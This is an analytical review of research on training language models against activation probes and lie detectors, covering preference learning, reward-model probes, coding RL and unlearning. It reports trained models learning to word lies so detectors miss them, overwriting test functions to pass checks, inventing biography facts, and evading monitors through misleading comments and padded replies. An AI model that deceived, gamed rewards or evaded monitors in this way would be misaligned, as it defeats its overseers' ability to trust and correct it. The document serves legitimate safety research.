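Toxicity and flattery are usually visible in a reply, but lies often aren't, and a rushed reviewer may prefer a pleasing lie to an awkward truth. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) simulates a developer with two kinds of reviewer. Cheap reviewers prefer lies because they don't notice them, while expensive reviewers notice every lie and reject most of them. The developer uses a lie detector to choose which replies go to the expensive reviewers.

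Cundy and Gleave built DolusChat, a dataset of 65,000 examples. Each contains background facts, a question, a truthful reply and a deceptive reply that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful reply describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies it and mentions that usage is up by 12%.

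The detector was a linear probe on the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fitted to 5% of the examples. Its AUC was 0.993, and the researchers could move its cutoff to catch more lies at the cost of more false alarms. They then labelled 58,500 pairs for preference training, with a formula in place of human reviewers. A truthful reply was worth 1, an undetected lie 2 and a detected lie −1. If two replies are worth A and B, the formula prefers the first with this probability:

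> e^A / (e^A + e^B)

An undetected lie therefore beats the truth 73% of the time. The same formula gives 12% for a detected lie, although the paper reports about 5%.

Now suppose the detector catches a share d of the model's lies. On average, a lie earns:

> 2 × (1 − d) − 1 × d = 2 − 3d

The truth always earns a reward of 1, while a lie earns 2 − 3d on average, where d is the detection rate. Lying therefore earns more only when d is below one third. The average reward for a lie is 0.29 at a detection rate of 57% and −0.4 at 80%. The labels lead to a similar conclusion, because at 57% detection the lie is labelled as the better response in only about 38% of pairs.

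But a model can learn to word its lies so that the detector misses most of them. If the detector catches only 5% of the model's lies, the average lie is worth 1.85, even if it catches most of the lies in the dataset. A detection rate above one third on the dataset therefore discourages lying only as long as the model hasn't learned to evade the detector.

The formula also shows that a detector is worth having when lies are rare. If half of the dataset's replies are deceptive and the detector catches 80% of them, the developer would send about 46% of all replies to the expensive reviewers, including those needed to fit the probe. Checking the same number at random would catch about 46% of the lies and lower the average value of a lie to 0.64, already less than that of a truthful reply. If 10% of replies are lies, a cheaper detector with the same detection rate needs expensive checks on only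 15% of replies. Checking 15% at random would leave the average lie worth 1.55, whereas the detector would still lower it to −0.4.

### Two ways of learning from the same labels

Cundy and Gleave first fine-tuned Llama on the preferred replies, which produced a model that seldom lied. They then trained it further with either DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). With DPO, the model learned directly from the labelled pairs. This is off-policy training, meaning that the model learns from replies it didn't write. With GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model wrote eight replies to each prompt, a reward model fitted to the labelled pairs scored them, and training made the higher-scoring replies more likely. GRPO is on-policy because the model learns from its own current replies.

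Three of their trained models show the contrast:

| Training | Detection rate when labelling | Replies that were lies |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of replies once the detection rate fell below roughly 70% to 75%. With DPO, lying rose gradually as detection got worse, but stayed below 25% of replies at the detection rates that Cundy and Gleave consider realistic. GPT-4o judged which replies were lies and agreed with human labels 91% of the time, so part of the 8% lying rate in the best GRPO model may be judging error.

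DPO trains a model on one lie and one truthful reply per question, and it is hard for the model to learn from these pairs which features let a lie go undetected. It can learn how often the labels favour lies overall, and its behaviour roughly followed that rate. GRPO compares many of the model's own attempts, so the model can find a wording that earns a high reward and repeat it.

The 2 − 3d formula can't explain why GRPO models became honest at high detection rates, because an undetected lie is still assigned a higher value than the truth. Part of the reason is probably that the reward model was trained on few undetected lies. Its 58,500 training pairs include about 25,000 of them at 57% detection, but only about 2,900 at 95%. With a second version of the reward model, which learned the assigned values directly and not just which reply was preferred, training needed a higher detection rate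 to produce honesty.

Cundy and Gleave doubt that this fully explains the result. As the detection rate rose from 70% to 88%, the share of undetected lies that the second reward model recognised fell only from 55% to 35%, while the rate of lying fell from about 90% to 25%. Ordinary lies also receive less reward when detection is high, so training may suppress lying before the model finds a wording that evades the detector.

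This is a reason to worry about more capable systems. Lie probes improved with model size, from an AUC of 0.981 for a 1-billion-parameter model to 0.995 for a 70-billion-parameter one. But a better reward model could also need fewer examples to learn which lies the probe misses. GRPO experiments with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters were too noisy to show which effect is larger.

### Keeping the model close to an honest one

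A KL penalty, which keeps the trained model's output probabilities close to those of a reference model, also made a large difference with GRPO. The reference here was the fine-tuned model that seldom lied. If training maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible model gives each reply this probability:

> π(reply) ∝ π₀(reply) × e^(reward / β)

The reward for an undetected lie is 1 higher than for the truth, so the optimal model's odds of telling such a lie rather than the truth are e^(1/β) times the reference model's. Suppose the reference model tells an undetected lie once in 1,000 replies and the truth otherwise. At β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, and the optimal model lies 96% of the time. At β = 1, they rise by a factor of 2.7, and it lies about 0.3% of the time. These numbers only illustrate why β matters, because the actual reward model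 had its own scale and training stopped well short of the optimum.

When the detection rate was about 70%, roughly 90% of replies contained undetected lies at values of β below 0.05, and the share of lies fell towards zero as β rose. β mattered much less when the detection rate was about 90%, and it made no significant difference for DPO. Very low values also damaged the writing. At β = 0.001, every reply used the same template, which began with a remark about responding with caution and had a few details filled in from the question.

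A strong KL penalty is useful only if the reference model is honest. The penalty also limits every other change training might make. Cundy and Gleave note that developers of reasoning models use increasingly weak KL penalties.

### Lies that escaped through their wording

The detector read only the original Llama's activations, both when it labelled the dataset and when the researchers later checked the trained models' replies. It was never applied to the model in training, and the trained models did not hide anything in their activations. The reward model learned from the labels which kinds of text the detector had missed, and GRPO taught the language model to write those kinds of text.

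In one test example, a visitor to a virtual museum asks whether anyone has independently verified a company's environmental record shown in an exhibit, which the background facts describe as fabricated. The dataset's lie is that outside auditors had verified the record, and the detector gave it a probability above 0.9999 of being deceptive. A GRPO model instead answered that the exhibit drew on public reports and needed no independent verification, and the detector gave this lie a probability of 0.0006. Cundy and Gleave also wrote a lie by hand using words common in truthful replies, such as "unfortunately", and the detector gave it 0.07.

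The detector responded to meaning as well as wording. It still flagged the museum lie in Russian and in rhyme, and inserting "not" and "don't" to make the lie true lowered the detector's probability of a lie to almost zero. The trained models also hadn't evaded it completely. Many lies from the model that lied 93% of the time scored below the cutoff used in training but well above typical truthful replies. A lower cutoff would have caught many of them but raised more false alarms.

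The original detector failed on the original model's activations for the text, so changes in the trained model's activations can't have caused the failure. Retraining a probe on the trained model's activations, which restored detection in several earlier experiments, would instead show whether that model represents its own evasive replies as lies.

### Updating lie probes during training

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* trains for honesty in the opposite way, by passing gradients through probes that it keeps updating. The researchers fitted the probes to examples in which models had followed or ignored an instruction to deceive. They then trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps on replies it had just written, pushing the activations in layers 20 to 35 to the honest side of every probe.

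The honesty test used 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. One prompt was a demand for an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original model wrote that the dinosaur was a hoax, while the trained model answered that it was real.

The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.75 with several linear probes per layer, and to 0.70 with several nonlinear ones. General ability stayed close to the original level, and the replies were coherent, unlike many in the same study's experiments on harmful requests. The scores are probably a little too high, because the researchers reported the best MASK score from each run's checkpoints. The rise from 0.47 to 0.75 is too large to be explained by this selection, but the ranking of the three designs is uncertain.

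On new examples of the kind they had learned from, newly fitted linear probes still told honest from dishonest replies with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, about the same as in the original model. On the MASK prompts, where the behaviour had changed, linear probes reached only 0.73 in the original model and 0.69 to 0.72 in the trained ones. Training the models hardly reduced the probes' performance on MASK, which was too low for reliable monitoring even before training.

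### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Activations the probe reads | Text used | Does anything else reward the behaviour? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wehner and Fritz, pairs | Original model's | Original model's replies | No | Toxic replies 23% → 14% |
| Wehner and Fritz, penalty | Trained model's | People's comments | Yes, the comments | 35%, against 38% without it |
| Papadatos and Freedman | Reward model's | Up to 32 new replies | Yes, with UltraRM | Less flattery |
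| Cundy and Gleave, DPO | Original model's | Fixed pairs | Yes, the labels | Under 25% lies |
| Cundy and Gleave, GRPO | Original model's | Model's newest replies | Yes, the labels | 8% to 93% lies |
| *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, honesty | Trained model's | Model's newest replies | No | Honesty 0.47 → 0.63–0.75 |

The two DPO experiments had similar results because the detector judged a fixed set of replies before training began, so the model could not learn from new replies that escaped detection. Papadatos and Freedman's selection from 32 replies allows a little search, but what it finds for one poem does not affect the replies to the next. Under GRPO, replies that escape detection do shape later ones, and the training run included 150,000 replies.

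Searching during training is dangerous mainly when fooling the probe earns a higher reward. Cundy and Gleave's labels gave an undetected lie twice the reward of the truth, whereas Wehner and Fritz's preference pairs never rewarded toxicity as such. A toxic reply that fooled the probe could be chosen by accident, but a harmless reply would work just as well. The low rate of evasion in the toxicity experiment therefore doesn't show that preference training would be equally safe for a behaviour that users or reviewers reward.

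When the gradient passes through the probe, models can learn to evade it even if nothing rewards harmful replies. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* used frozen probes and a loss that didn't favour harmful replies, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1, stayed above 0.40.

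These studies also differ in model, behaviour and data, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the gradient. Fel and colleagues isolated it by training with the same kind of harmfulness probe in two ways, either passing the gradient through the probe or using its score only as a reward. They tested both on Mistral 7B and on a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. After 50 updates with the gradient passing through the probe, the original probe's AUC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64, whether or not the researchers kept refitting the probe used for training. When the score was only a reward, the AUC was still 0.84 to 0.86. They ran each setting only once, but the gap appeared in both models.

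## Can probe readings serve as rewards in reinforcement learning?

A probe's score can be the main reward in reinforcement learning, not just a penalty on bad replies. This is tempting when checking each reply properly would take too many resources. With such a reward, one model learned to retract or correct many of its own false claims, but another became much worse at simple arithmetic while its probe score rose almost to 1.

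### Teaching a model to revise its own claims

A long answer about history or law can contain more than 60 factual claims, and checking one may take a web search. *Features as Rewards*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, aims to make Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized Google model, hallucinate less. It estimates that having Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model, supply the rewards using web search would cost about $344,000 for the first 300 training steps. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

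Gemma writes a long answer to a question. One probe reads the activations at each token and marks where each factual claim begins and ends. Another reads the activations across a claim and estimates the probability that Gemma made it up. If the probability is above a cutoff, the claim is sent back to Gemma in a separate conversation, where Gemma has to maintain, retract or correct it and write a response that matches that choice.

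Two further probes grade these responses, one for retractions and one for corrections. A good retraction only has to identify the error and admit uncertainty, while a good correction also has to replace the error with something true. Gemini labelled the training examples for all four probes, so each probe approximates Gemini's check with less compute. Reinforcement learning then makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. Because retracting is easier than correcting, the researchers also adjusted the rewards during training to keep the ratio of corrections to retractions near 60 to 40.

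The grading probes read a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processes the response, so the model in training could fool them only through its wording. The researchers also kept the probes simple, because a large reward model can fit a limited set of labels in many ways, including ways that reward nonsense. Finally, they multiplied the probe's score by two others:

> reward = legibility × relevance × probe score

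The original Gemma scores legibility and relevance from the text itself. Suppose a sensible correction scores 0.9 on each and 0.7 on the probe. Its reward is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 0.57. A garbled response that scored 0.99 on the probe but only 0.1 for legibility would earn less than 0.1. Neither of the extra scores checks facts, so a fluent, relevant but false correction would still earn a high reward if it scored highly on the probe.

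### What makes up the 58%

After 360 training steps, the system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. That figure includes the probes that find doubtful claims, and it also depends on sampling 32 responses to each flagged claim and letting the grading probes choose the best. For every 100 hallucinations in the original model's answers, the reduction breaks down like this:

| Source of the reduction | Hallucinations removed | Left |
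|---|---|---|
| The trained model's own writing | 10 | 90 |
| Placing responses in the answer as the model writes it | 35 | 55 |
| Responses that resolve an error, on balance | 13 | 42 |

The 10 points are the only part the model achieves without the probes. Training rewarded only the responses to flagged claims, so this improvement in ordinary writing is a side effect. The model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so the improvement did not come from saying less. Gemini preferred the trained model's answer in 50.9% of 1,000 pairs.

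The 35 points come from the effect of a retraction or correction on the rest of the answer. Gemma makes fewer false claims once its own retraction is part of the text it is continuing. Much of this effect doesn't need reinforcement learning. The trained model achieved a 31% reduction when its responses were kept out of the text. The untrained Gemma did about as well with the same probes and its own responses placed in the text.

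The last 13 points are small because the probes miss many errors and Gemma mishandles many of those they find. In a test with responses placed in the text, the probes caught 56% of the hallucinations. Gemma corrected 22% of those and properly retracted 36%. About 15% of the claims the probes flagged were not hallucinations.

So there is evidence of a real but modest change in the model itself. It writes somewhat more accurately without help and revises its claims better when asked. The rest of the 58% depends on probes running alongside it. The researchers also found that the difference between the trained and original models' output probabilities was 10% to 20% larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones. This is consistent with a targeted change, but the results varied a lot between training runs and don't show what changed in the layers. Gemini both labelled the probes' training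 data and judged the final answers, so an error it regularly misses would count as a success at both stages. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

### Checking the probes after training

The researchers tested whether the grading probes still worked by running them on the trained model's own activations and again picking the best of 32 responses. The shares of hallucinations corrected and retracted were almost the same as with the frozen copy. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single training run. Picking the best response also depends only on the order of the scores, so, as with AUC, the scores could all have shifted without affecting the result.

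The probes that find doubtful claims were never part of the reward. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims they flagged were hallucinations, and they caught 56% to 61% of all hallucinations. These figures can't be compared directly with the second probe's original AUC of 0.94, because in that earlier test Gemini had marked where each claim began and ended. Running the same full test on the original Gemma would show whether training had made the probes less accurate.

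Another result suggests that the grading probes have few easily found blind spots. When probe scores were used to select among responses by the untrained Gemma, the share of selected responses that Gemini judged successful kept rising as the number of candidates grew, up to 256 per claim. At 256, selecting by probe score beat selecting by Gemma's own written ratings by nearly 15 percentage points. If many bad responses had scored very highly, taking the highest score out of 256 should have begun to select them. However, training can search harder than this, because each update builds on the rewards for earlier responses.

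The researchers conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier here than evading the probe, but caution that this might change with more training. The frozen copy's contribution is unclear, and measuring it would take a second run in which the probes read the model being trained.

### Penalising cheats in a coding task

Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiment on cheating, described in earlier sections, grew out of their blog post *Steering RL Training* (2025). In that version, Qwen3-4B earned 3 points when its program passed the tests and another 0.5 for valid code. Before training, it tried in fewer than 0.1% of replies to overwrite the function that ran the tests. After 200 training steps without a monitor, it cheated successfully in 79% of replies.

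The researchers then subtracted 3 points whenever a monitor flagged a program as cheating. They compared four kinds of monitor, with three training runs for each. A monitor that was always right kept cheating at about 0%. When they made that monitor wrong at random 10% of the time, the model learned to cheat in one of the three runs, and the average cheating rate was 15%. A linear probe fitted to examples of this same cheat was right only 80% of the time during training, yet the model didn't learn to cheat in any of the three runs. A language model judge (Claude Haiku 4.5) was right about half the time, but it caught 85% to 95% of cheats and gave some protection. Its many false alarms left the model worse at programming.

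*Steering RL Training* suggests that the probe may have beaten a more accurate monitor because the probe detects some precursor of cheating. A simpler explanation is that the probe's 80% accuracy doesn't show how many cheats it would have caught. At most three of the roughly 51,000 programs in each probe run cheated, so the figure measures almost nothing except false alarms on honest programs. The difference could also be luck, since each monitor had only three runs.

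The signs of evasion came from runs in which the researchers dropped flagged programs from training instead of penalising them. In one of the three such probe runs, the probe's accuracy started high and then fell sharply. The probe was soon flagging more than half of all programs, and most of those left in training were cheats it had missed. The missed cheats had more comments than the ones it caught, including some that misdescribed the code. In a run with the language model judge, replies grew to over 1,000 tokens just as cheating became widespread, and the judge was wrong about most of the longest replies. *Steering RL Training* treats both cases as only suggestive.

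In their later paper, Wong and colleagues found another weakness in dropping programs. Even when they dropped every true cheat, the model learned to cheat in four of ten runs. Some programs overwrote the tests but also solved the problem, so they didn't count as cheats, and training kept rewarding overwriting.

### When does cheating pay?

In the later paper, most runs learned to cheat despite a penalty from a probe. Unlike in the earlier paper, the researchers had fitted this probe to general examples of deception and sycophancy, not to the cheat itself. On test programs it caught 51% of cheats and wrongly flagged 10% of honest programs.

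Some arithmetic shows why that wasn't enough. Let s be the chance that an honest attempt passes the tests, r the share of cheats that the monitor flags, f the share of honest programs that it flags, and P the penalty. On average an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 3s − Pf, and a cheat earns 3.5 − Pr. Cheating therefore pays more when:

> 3(1 − s) > P(r − f)

At the start of training the model solved about 20% of the problems, so the left side was 2.4. With a penalty of 3, the deception probe made the right side only about 1.2. The model could therefore earn more reward by cheating, without first learning to evade the probe. Honesty would have earned more only if the model could solve more than about 59% of the problems. With a monitor that is wrong 10% of the time, the right side would be 2.4, so cheating and honesty would earn the same reward at the start of training.

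If the model can never solve a particular problem, s is 0 for that problem, whatever the average, and the left side is 3. A penalty of 3 then doesn't make honest answers score higher than cheating, however good the monitor is. *Steering RL Training* found this pattern in the run that got past the 90% monitor, where cheating received an average reward of 0.8 and wrong answers usually received 0.5. A larger penalty would make cheating score lower than wrong answers, but it would also increase the punishment for every false alarm.

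Very strong penalties caused a different failure. When Wong and colleagues made the penalty proportional to the probe's score and doubled its weight, 40% of the runs collapsed into writing useless programs that the probe scored low. One just printed "Hello, world!". These programs didn't cheat, but they got more reward than honest attempts that failed and were flagged by the probe.

The formula is only a guide to the incentive, because it leaves out how behaviour changes during training. With a lower cutoff, the deception probe caught 88% of cheats but also flagged 40% of honest programs, which improves the right side of the formula only to about 1.4. Yet monitors that caught more cheats suppressed cheating better. Cheats are very rare at first, so a probe that flags nearly all of them may stop cheating from becoming common.

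One run with a low cutoff also shows that a falling probe score can be harmless. At first the probe flagged about 60% of programs, although none of them cheated. Over 400 steps the model's activations shifted until the probe flagged almost nothing, which resembled evasion but removed only false alarms.

### A correctness probe as the only reward

In *Features as Rewards*, the probe replaced a trusted check that took a lot of resources to run. *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026), a Stanford course project, instead used a probe to replace a check that takes almost no resources, so any disagreement between the two is easy to see. The task was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines a few numbers to reach a target. Yeung and Ramaswamy first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, with rewards for right answers. A linear probe at the end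 of the model's reasoning then distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.98.

The probe was useful for choosing between answers. When it picked the best of 16 attempts, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%. Yeung and Ramaswamy then continued training with the probe's estimate as the only reward:

| Training step | Average probe score | Average score from the exact check |
|---|---|---|
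| 0 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| 60 | 0.95 | 0.39 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.32 |

The exact-check score, which is close to the share of right answers, fell by 25 points. On separate test problems, the accuracy of the model's first answers fell from 55% to 24%. In a second run that started from a weaker model, it fell from 29% to 7%.

In the second run, the model had learned to write in stock phrases. The probe came from a model whose right answers tended to contain phrases such as "step by step" and "this works". Yeung and Ramaswamy counted seven kinds of stock phrase. They found at least three kinds in 15% of replies from the probe's source model, and in every reply from the model trained in the second run. Asked to make 25 from 62, 58, 89 and 68, the trained model reasoned in this style but answered (62 − 58) × (89 − 68), which is 84.

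They also report that the probe's direction gained influence over the model's answers, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for the change in style. After training, pushing activations along the probe's direction gave 8 points higher accuracy than pushing them in a random direction. That difference is about eight answers out of 97, and a push twice as strong lowered accuracy by 5 points.

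Yeung and Ramaswamy ran the probe on a separate reference model, but they reloaded that model from the latest trained version each round. The project therefore doesn't test the safeguard in *Features as Rewards*, which keeps the reference model frozen. Stock phrases could probably have distorted the probe's readings on a frozen model too, because they are part of the text it processes.

### Using the probe without making it the goal

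Yeung and Ramaswamy also propose using the probe only as a baseline. Their training method compares each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same problem, and reinforces the reply if it did better. They would keep the exact check as the reward but replace the others' average reward with the probe's average estimate for them, b. This subtracts b ∇log π(y) from the update for a reply y. Averaged over all replies, that term is:

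> Σ π(y) b ∇log π(y) = b Σ ∇π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

Because the probabilities always sum to 1 and b doesn't depend on the reply in question, the probe can change how noisy the updates are but not the average direction of training. Training would therefore not reward the model for fooling the probe. Yeung and Ramaswamy wrote the code for this version but did not run it, so its safety has been shown mathematically but not tested. The same mathematics gives no reason to expect a more accurate model, except perhaps through less noisy training.

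They also tested two compromises. One multiplied the probe's score by the result of the exact check, so a wrong answer received a reward of at most 0.1, however it was written. First-answer accuracy was 61.1%, compared with 58.3% when training used the exact check alone. In the other, the model wrote eight replies to each problem and learned only from the four that the probe scored highest, which gave 59.8%. Neither gain was significant in the more cautious analysis, but neither model collapsed. Both methods still need the exact check, which is unavailable for the tasks where developers most want a probe.

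Goodfire's later work on cheating uses probes only for detection. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports cheating in 50% to 96% of attempts by three large open models on three benchmarks for AI agents. The researchers used simple made-up coding examples to find a direction in the activations that accompanies cheating. The direction is also active on text about computers designed to do well on speed tests, which suggests that it represents something broader than cheating at code. Probes on the models' activations caught some cases that a language model missed when it read the models' reasoning.

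Goodfire suggests pausing training when such a probe detects cheating, or using the probe to find and repair tasks that invite cheating. It says that research on preventing models from learning to cheat is ongoing. Repairing a task removes the reward for cheating without rewarding the model for a low probe score. If developers repaired only the tasks on which the probe fired, there would still be some selection for cheats that the probe missed, because those would keep earning rewards.

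### How easy is honest behaviour to find?

The coding task most directly tests whether it matters how easily a model can earn its reward honestly. Wong and colleagues trained models on three sets of problems, of which Qwen could initially solve 20%, 38% and 49%. Without a monitor, models learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set and in 60% of runs on the easiest, where cheating also appeared about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the training time on the easiest set made little difference, so easier problems did more than delay cheating.

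Without a penalty, cheating always gets at least as much reward as solving the problem honestly, so the easier problems must have helped in some other way. One likely reason is how GRPO weighs rewards. It compares 16 replies to the same problem and divides each reply's difference from the average reward by the standard deviation. If one reply cheats and the other 15 fail, the cheating reply's reward is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If half of the replies pass, it is only 1 standard deviation above, and the honest solutions are reinforced just as strongly.

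The contrast is starker for hallucination. Wong and colleagues also trained Qwen to write short biographies, with a reward that weighted the number of factual claims twice as heavily as either their accuracy or the writing quality. The model learned to invent dates and places. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, where 1 means at least 15 claims, while the share of claims supported by Wikipedia fell from 23% to 11%. A penalty from a hallucination probe made no difference at first. An improved version reduced the share of heavily invented biographies by only 9 percentage points, compared with 86 points when a stronger language model acted as judge.

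The probe caught 68% of such biographies in a test before training but only about 30% of those produced during training. In *Features as Rewards*, a model that couldn't produce the right answer could always retract its claim and earn a good reward. In the biography task, a model that had learned only five facts about someone could earn the full reward for detail only by inventing more. The experiments also differ in model size, the data used to train the probes and whether the probe read a frozen copy, so having an honest option may not explain the whole difference.

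Even a poor probe can help when honest answers earn more reward than sycophantic ones. In another task, Qwen answered patients' questions and earned 1 point for agreeing with a doctor's answer, but only 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's wrong suggestion. The sycophancy probe had an AUC of 0.65, and using it as a penalty had no effect. Wong and colleagues then lowered the probe's cutoff, switched to easier questions and dropped flagged replies instead of penalising them. Agreement with wrong suggestions fell by 22 percentage points, to about the level of a model trained without the half-point reward, while correct answers fell by about 1 percentage point.

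But a model can lose honest behaviour that it already shows. At the start of the first Countdown run, the model already solved more than half of the puzzles. The probe came to score its wrong answers as highly as right ones, so the reward no longer favoured solving the puzzles.

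## Can training change a representation without penalising a detector?

Several methods act on a model's activations during training without rewarding a low probe score. Some edit the activations, others give a hidden layer a fixed target, as REPA does for image generators, and one makes the model easier for a probe to read. These methods remove the direct pressure to evade a probe, but a model may still re-encode a property that the rest of its training rewards.

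### Removing a direction while the model learns

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can change its behaviour far beyond that task. A model trained to write code with hidden security flaws may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg et al., 2025) mentions a model that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question. The training examples fit both the rule "write insecure code" and the rule "be malicious", and a model that learns the second rule behaves harmfully outside coding too.

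Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), a method from 2025, blocks the second rule. Developers first look for directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept. During fine-tuning they delete those directions each time the model runs. For one direction v of length 1, the operation is:

> edited h = h − (v·h)v

During fine-tuning, the developers delete the direction v, so later layers receive nothing along it and using it can't lower the loss. They stop deleting it once fine-tuning ends.

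According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), CAFT cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in two models with 24 and 32 billion parameters, and offered a better trade-off than the alternatives tested. But using CAFT on a new model requires training a sparse autoencoder (a network that splits activations into candidate concepts) and interpreting those concepts by hand. Whether CAFT works across a wider range of models is unknown.

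### How easy must the alternative be?

Neel Nanda, who worked on CAFT, gives a general reason to expect such methods to work in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*. Gradient descent usually finds the solution that is easiest to learn, so when a model can do well without getting round the intervention, getting round it only has to be harder to learn than the alternative. The intervention has to be very robust if the model has no other way to do well. He thinks the CAFT results "somewhat" support this.

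Suppose a model is trained to output 1 and its output is 2a + b, where the weight a controls malice, b controls a narrow coding habit, and both start at 0. Malice has the larger multiplier because the model already represents it strongly. Gradient descent on the squared error moves a twice as fast as b and stops at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, so the malice term contributes 0.8 of the output. If developers delete the malice direction during training, b rises to 1, and a is still 0 when they stop deleting it.

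Suppose they missed a second, weaker direction for malice, with a multiplier of m. By the same calculation, the missed direction supplies m²/(m² + 1) of the output, which is 20% if m is 0.5 and 69% if m is 1.5. Nanda is therefore right to compare the two routes, but the harder route still supplies part of the output. If there is no narrow habit to learn, even a very weak missed direction supplies all of it.

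Fel and colleagues' artificial network was close to that last case. It needed the erased feature for high accuracy, and it rebuilt it. Their DINOv2 experiment fits the argument less well. The network could have classified each photograph by the bird alone, but it still kept a nonlinear code for the background, so an alternative has to be easy to learn as well as available.

### Adding the trait so that the weights need not learn it

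Preventative steering, also from 2025, does the reverse of CAFT and adds the unwanted trait during training. Developers ask the model the same questions under an "evil" and a "helpful" system prompt, and average its activations over each set of replies. The difference between the two averages is a persona vector, e, which they add to one layer throughout fine-tuning:

> edited h = h + αe

Developers can add a vector to a model's hidden activations during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the model then doesn't need to shift in that vector's direction to fit the data. Developers stop adding the vector once training is over.

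In the calculation above, steering adds a constant s to the output, which becomes 2a + b + s. If s is 1, there is no error left to correct, so the model learns neither malice nor the narrow habit. CAFT, by contrast, pushes learning towards the narrow habit.

Kaczér and colleagues' results fit this account. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on flawed code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice, with α = 5. Another model then judged the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions and to new questions from the training domain. Harmful answers in the training domain are a sign of how well the model could learn from its data.

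| Training data | Harmful, general questions | With steering | Harmful, training domain | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering cut emergent misalignment by 97% on average, and the models wrote fewer incoherent answers. But only the code model learned its own domain as well as it did without steering, probably because an evil persona can give bad legal advice without further training, whereas writing subtly flawed code takes some learning. In a 32-billion-parameter version, steering cut harmful medical answers from 64% to 3%, so the larger model learned even less from its training data.

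The side effects of steering on harmless tasks depended on the kind of training. Steered models learned arithmetic with swapped operators about as well as unsteered ones, and did better on questions in Faroese (49% against 42%). A KL penalty, which also suppressed emergent misalignment, stopped the model from learning the swapped operators at all. But in reinforcement learning on school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering, stayed at 66% with steering at α = 1, and fell to 38% at α = 5.

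One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own attempts while the vector distorts its activations. It may learn to counteract the vector instead of learning mathematics. A system prompt telling the model to be evil did no harm in the same test (91%), so the evil persona alone doesn't seem to be the problem.

Training with that system prompt is itself a method, inoculation prompting, which *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) recommends as simpler than steering. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that when the training prompt was restored, the unwanted trait could be stronger than in a model trained without the prompt. The researchers did not test preventative steering, but a steered model has also learned to fit its data with the trait present, so anything that later produces the same activations might bring the behaviour back. Adding the vector to the finished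 model would test this directly.

Changing the training data worked nearly as well as steering in the smaller model. Kaczér and colleagues mixed 5% ordinary, harmless examples into the data, choosing those to which misaligned models assigned much lower probability than an aligned model did. This cut emergent misalignment by 94% without impairing learning in the training domain. They prefer this method overall, although in the larger model, mixing in 5% was much less effective than steering.

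They also tried a loss that kept activations at every fifth layer close to the original model's. It had almost no effect at any strength they tested, so acting on hidden layers is not enough by itself.

### Sending hazardous knowledge to a random point

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), from 2024, sets a hidden layer's target outright. It aims to make a model forget hazardous knowledge, for example about biological weapons. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, training pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a fixed random vector and holds those for ordinary text where they were:

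> loss = ‖h − cu‖² on hazardous text + α‖h − h₀‖² on ordinary text

Here u is a random vector of length 1, c sets how far the target lies from the origin, and h₀ is the original model's activation. The loss contains no probe, and no term rewards the model for still answering hazardous questions.

*Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports that, after RMU, Zephyr-7B scored 31% on the biology part of WMDP and 28% on the cybersecurity part. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. The model still scored 57% on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

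These scores don't show that the knowledge is gone. The usual set-up targets layer 7 and changes weights only in layers 5 to 7, so anything stored in later layers is still there, but those layers receive noise instead of the input they need to use it.

The best evidence that a model keeps unlearned knowledge comes from training it further. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) reviews studies in which such knowledge returned, including one from 2024 in which ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated data brought it back. This is stronger evidence than recovery after training on examples of the old behaviour, because unrelated data can't teach the missing facts, so the model must have kept them in some form.

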